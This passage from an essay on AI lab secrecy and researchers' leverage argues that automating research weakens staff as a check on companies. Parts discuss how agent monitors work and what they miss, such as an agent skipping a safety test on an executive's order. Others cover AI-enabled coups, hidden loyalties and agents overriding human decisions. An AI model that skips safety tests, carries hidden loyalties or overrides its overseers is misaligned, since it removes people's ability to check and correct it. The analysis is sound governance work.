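Labs were far more open when the community formed. In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's architecture, size, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. By 2024 the limits also affected work on risk. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said its communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. DeepMind later introduced a six-month delay for some papers.

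Companies have also restricted access to information among their own staff. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a practice called tenting. Staff who worked on its o1 model could discuss it in shared offices only after checking that their listeners were also on the project. OpenAI kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection and put fingerprint locks on some rooms.

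Such compartments reduce the number of people who can notice a breach, and they make those who speak up about one easier to identify. If 1,000 employees know about a design and somebody objects to it outside the company, there are 1,000 suspects. If only 20 know, a security team can interview all of them in a week.

Suppose a safety researcher at Anthropic wants to know whether OpenAI is training a model whose reasoning people can't read. The researcher could ask an old colleague at OpenAI, but answering honestly would mean leaking company information. An evaluator such as METR might know, but would have promised to keep it confidential. Researchers at different companies can agree on a norm by reading the same papers, but to learn whether anyone is breaking it, they need information that their contracts usually forbid them to exchange.

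In the two-lab game, a penalty of 2 deters a lab only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. If a few dismissals make people half as willing to talk, a 60% chance of discovery falls to 30%. A lab that would have kept the safeguard then skips it, even though the researchers' values and willingness to protest have not changed.

A small risk of dismissal is enough to silence people. Even a 1% chance is expensive for someone with millions in unvested shares, and a researcher gains nothing personally from a frank call with an outside safety group. If the company does not explain which calls it objects to, the sensible response is to stop making any, including those it would have approved.

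### Good reasons for secrecy

Some people do try to steal from the labs. A few weeks before the dismissals, according to Free Press Journal, police arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China. A stolen model would come without its developer's safeguards, so a researcher who cares about safety should also want good security. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board argued for more security.

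Some findings are dangerous to share. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first, restricted access to the findings inside their companies, and named neither the algorithms nor the methods. The weaknesses do not affect newer standards, and both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. An employee who sent the method to a friend at another lab for a second opinion could do enormous damage, even with good motives.

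Nobody published the method, but the companies announced that the weaknesses existed and said what people should do about them. A competent outsider still checked the claim. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

The secrecy is also temporary, because the method will matter less once people have replaced the vulnerable systems. It may end sooner, because if two labs could find such weaknesses separately, a third can too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warned that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

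Researchers have much less reason to keep quiet when the secret is that a company has dropped a safeguard. Knowing that a model's reasoning is hidden isn't enough to build the model, though it might suggest to a competitor that the technique works. Companies often put technical details and information about safeguards in the same document and mark all of it confidential. A researcher who wants to discuss the safeguard then has to decide alone which sentences are safe to share, and may not learn whether the company agrees until a meeting with its security team.

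### What clear rules would have to specify

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A usable answer would have to distinguish between recipients as well as kinds of information. METR, under contract to investigate an incident, needs information that an employee's friend at Anthropic does not. The table gives one possible scheme.

| Information | Evaluator under contract | Safety researcher at another lab |
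|---|---|---|
| Safety test results for a released model | Yes | Yes |
| How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down | Yes | Yes, as a single figure |
| Facts about an incident | Yes | Once the company has told those affected |
| Architecture and training methods | Where the audit requires it | No |
| Method for an attack or a weapon | Only specialists whom the company or government has cleared | No |

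Labs would find the second row the hardest to accept, because the figure may help competitors guess at their designs. But without that row, researchers elsewhere could not tell whether a lab was keeping its models' reasoning readable.

No scheme will cover every case, so employees also need somebody who can answer questions quickly. During an incident, an evaluator may need, within hours, a list of the tools an agent could use. If the company's lawyers take two weeks to answer, the employee has to choose between obstructing the audit and breaking the rule. The company could name an officer who must decide within a day and keep a written record to protect both sides. Any talk of joint limits on architectures would also need antitrust advice.

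The rules should say which devices and apps people may use. A company can reasonably require staff to keep records of official contacts with evaluators, which would rule out disappearing messages in those contacts. It should also state explicitly when it may ask to inspect a personal phone and what happens to an employee who refuses.

Penalties need separate rules. An employee who opens the wrong email and reports it within minutes has done what a security team should want, and dismissing people for that would teach others to keep quiet about mistakes. In serious cases, the company could give its reasons in writing and let the employee respond to someone outside the security team and the employee's own management. That person could see the confidential evidence, so the company would not have to publish it.

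A company's new rules should apply only to conduct after it announces them. The three researchers said OpenAI had punished conduct that it considered normal a month earlier, while OpenAI said its policies were clear. If OpenAI had published a dated policy on outside contacts, anyone could check who was right.

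## What happens to researchers' bargaining power when AI does the research

Clear rules would make it safer for researchers to object, but researchers also need leverage over the company. In most of the cases since 2018, they had leverage because companies could not easily replace them or, as Belfield put it, "continue with just a skeleton crew". AI systems that do research may weaken that leverage by letting a company substitute computing power for people.

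### How much of the work AI already does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it warned that lines of code overstate the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Anthropic's best model had raised their output about fourfold. Redwood Research doubted that estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guessed that people working five times faster would be enough to double the pace of AI progress, so a true fourfold gain would have nearly doubled it.

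Writing code is only part of research. In September Anthropic published a broader measure, based on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervised. It did none of the work without human involvement. Claude also rated the tasks, so the figures are less independent than they look.

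By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). This figure measures how long agents run, and an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful, although Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of research output. Success rates are more informative. In October, agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

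These gains have not yet led the labs to shrink, and Zeki Data's figures showed research staff still growing rapidly at Anthropic and OpenAI. The number of people who work on each new model is harder to establish. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 had more than 3,000, but companies differ in whom they credit, and both papers came out before agents did much of the work.

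Companies are also spending heavily on agents for the researchers they have. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher's use of coding agents rose from about $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, more than the top salary in Belfield's 2020 range for inexperienced specialists.

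So far, agents seem to add to researchers' work more than they replace researchers. But in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, which The Rundown AI also reported, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Managers who would make that trade will worry less about a researcher resigning.

### What a walkout would cost

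Suppose the resignation of 50 researchers would delay a lab's next model by 20 weeks. If AI systems can do three quarters of their work, the delay falls to 5 weeks.

This calculation assumes that the delay is proportional to the work left undone, that the AI systems perform as well without the people who directed them, and that the remaining colleagues can absorb the last quarter of the work. Suppose instead that this work includes judging whether a training run is sound enough to continue, and that the lab needs 12 weeks to find and prepare someone it trusts to do it. The model will then be 12 weeks late, however fast AI does everything else.

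A week's delay also sets a lab back further when research is moving faster. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If competing labs all progress at that rate, losing 5 weeks puts a lab as far behind as losing 9.5 weeks once did.

| Situation | Delay | Ground lost, in weeks at the old pace |
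|---|---|---|
| No automation | 20 weeks | 20 |
| AI does three quarters, and colleagues absorb the rest | 5 weeks | 9.5 |
| AI does three quarters, but replacing a key judge takes 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 22.8 |

Automation therefore cuts the researchers' leverage by about half if colleagues can absorb the remaining work, but slightly increases it if they can't. Their leverage also depends heavily on who leaves. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A lab could probably cope better without the people who monitor training than without its inference engineers.

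A strike would also need more participants. If a lab with 1,000 researchers needs at least 900 to keep operating, 101 strikers can stop it. If AI agents allow any 250 researchers to run the lab, 751 have to strike. Only the 2023 revolt at OpenAI had that much support, and no protest about safety or military work has come near it.

For now, a lab could not run for long on agents alone. At OpenAI, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. The research strikes that DeepMind's staff planned could therefore still disrupt the company's research. But in the two-lab game, a company that can use AI to do three quarters of the objectors' work reduces a penalty of 2 to 0.5, which is low enough that it gains by skipping the safeguard.

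If researchers refused to train a dangerous model, the company could also move its chips and agents to other projects. A similar shift occurred after OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments on 7 August. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads that OpenAI analysed, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. A refusal would still be worthwhile if the other models were safer, but it would cost the company much less than if the chips sat idle.

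### Fewer people to notice or object

Automation can make a breach more likely to go unreported even if management doesn't try to keep it secret, because fewer people take part in the work. Suppose each person who sees a lab skip a safeguard has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people see it, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If agents do most of the work and only 10 people see it, the chance is 18%. In the two-lab game with a penalty of 2, a lab would keep the safeguard if 50 people would see it skipped, but not if only 10 would.

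Colleagues may also learn less from one another. In 2026, attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help. An employee quoted by Anthropic said work had run on small favours between people, and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". A conversation about a broken script can turn into one about why a team is rushing its tests. Such contact helps to hold an epistemic community together, so agents could weaken the community while making its members more productive.

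But agents leave detailed records. Anthropic checks its agents' actions as they happen, and in August its systems blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 reach a human reviewer, according to IT之家. An investigator with full access to such records could reconstruct a decision more reliably than by interviewing staff months later.

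But the company owns the records and decides what its monitors flag. A monitor that catches agents disobeying instructions may not flag an agent that skips a safety test because an executive told it to. An engineer given the same instruction might have asked why, complained to colleagues or gone to a regulator.

Outside evaluators could replace some of the lost witnesses. In September, Anthropic promised them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. METR has already had unusual access to study how far AI is speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that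 could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and explain how far they rested on redacted evidence, but researchers at other labs could not check its reasoning.

### The people who are still hard to replace

As AI speeds up parts of a project, the work it cannot do takes up a growing share of the total time. Suppose AI takes over 15 weeks of a 20-week project and does that work ten times faster. If each stage has to wait for the one before, the project now takes 6.5 weeks, and the 5 weeks of work left to people have gone from 25% of the project's time to 77%. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic has already found that human review of code is a bottleneck.

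Judging what to do next seems to be the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked its models what they would have done. A copy of Claude that knew how each session ended preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's move 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025, and 64% for the best in April 2026. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher's next move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Good researchers evidently still had an advantage, although one at OpenAI told interviewers they had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

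A small group with this kind of judgement could be powerful, because twenty people can agree on a demand in one meeting and management would struggle to replace them all. However, the researchers left after automation would mostly be senior people whom management had promoted, often with large shareholdings, and they could be the least inclined to use their leverage.

Safety work might be an exception, because a lab can't simply trust an AI system to judge whether that system is safe. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its models. Yet agents can already do some of the underlying research. In an experiment Anthropic published in April, agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000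 of computing. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

Even if judging safety well still requires people, they have leverage only if the company needs their approval. Otherwise, a manager can overrule an internal reviewer or release a model without a review. If a law or a major customer requires a named person to certify the model, that person can stop the release by refusing. Illinois's requirement for independent audits may give some people this power, though they would be outside auditors rather than the labs' own staff.

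### Human cooperation as a check on leaders

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a related argument about governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who try to seize power illegally have always needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do these jobs, a leader could use obedient systems in place of people who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues included the heads of AI companies among those who might gain this kind of power.

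The same reasoning applies to an executive who wants to release a model that the safety staff consider dangerous. The executive needs people to train the model, test it and prepare the release, and automation reduces the number who have to agree. But even before automation, staff were a weaker check on a company than soldiers are on a coup. A coup may succeed or fail in a few days, so a refusal at the right moment can decide it. Researchers who refuse to work usually only delay a project, and the company can look for replacements. Soldiers who disobey an illegal order also have the law on their side, whereas releasing a dangerous model may be lawful.

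Companies also face courts, regulators and investors, which their leaders cannot replace with AI. Losing staff cooperation as a check would therefore be less serious at a company than in a state, provided these outside checks work. They would work less well if they had relied mainly on staff for information.

As researchers' labour matters less, power moves to whoever controls the models and the computing power, whether that is an executive, a board or an investor, so automation does not always favour the chief executive. If AI had been able to do most of the work at OpenAI in November 2023, the board could have let the staff leave and kept control of the research, though Microsoft might still have continued it elsewhere.

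Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and that outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. A lab could also train its agents to refuse to falsify a safety test, which would restore part of the check that human staff provided. But the lab could retrain an agent that became inconvenient, so outsiders would need to test the version the lab was using. Agents that disobeyed whenever they judged a decision unsafe would also be dangerous, because people might be unable to correct them when they were wrong.

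Researchers who want to constrain their employers therefore have reason to act while they are still scarce. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If management can withdraw a promise, it may keep that promise only as long as staff can punish it for backing out. Researchers would do better to use their current leverage to secure legal duties and access for outside evaluators, which could remain after that leverage is gone.
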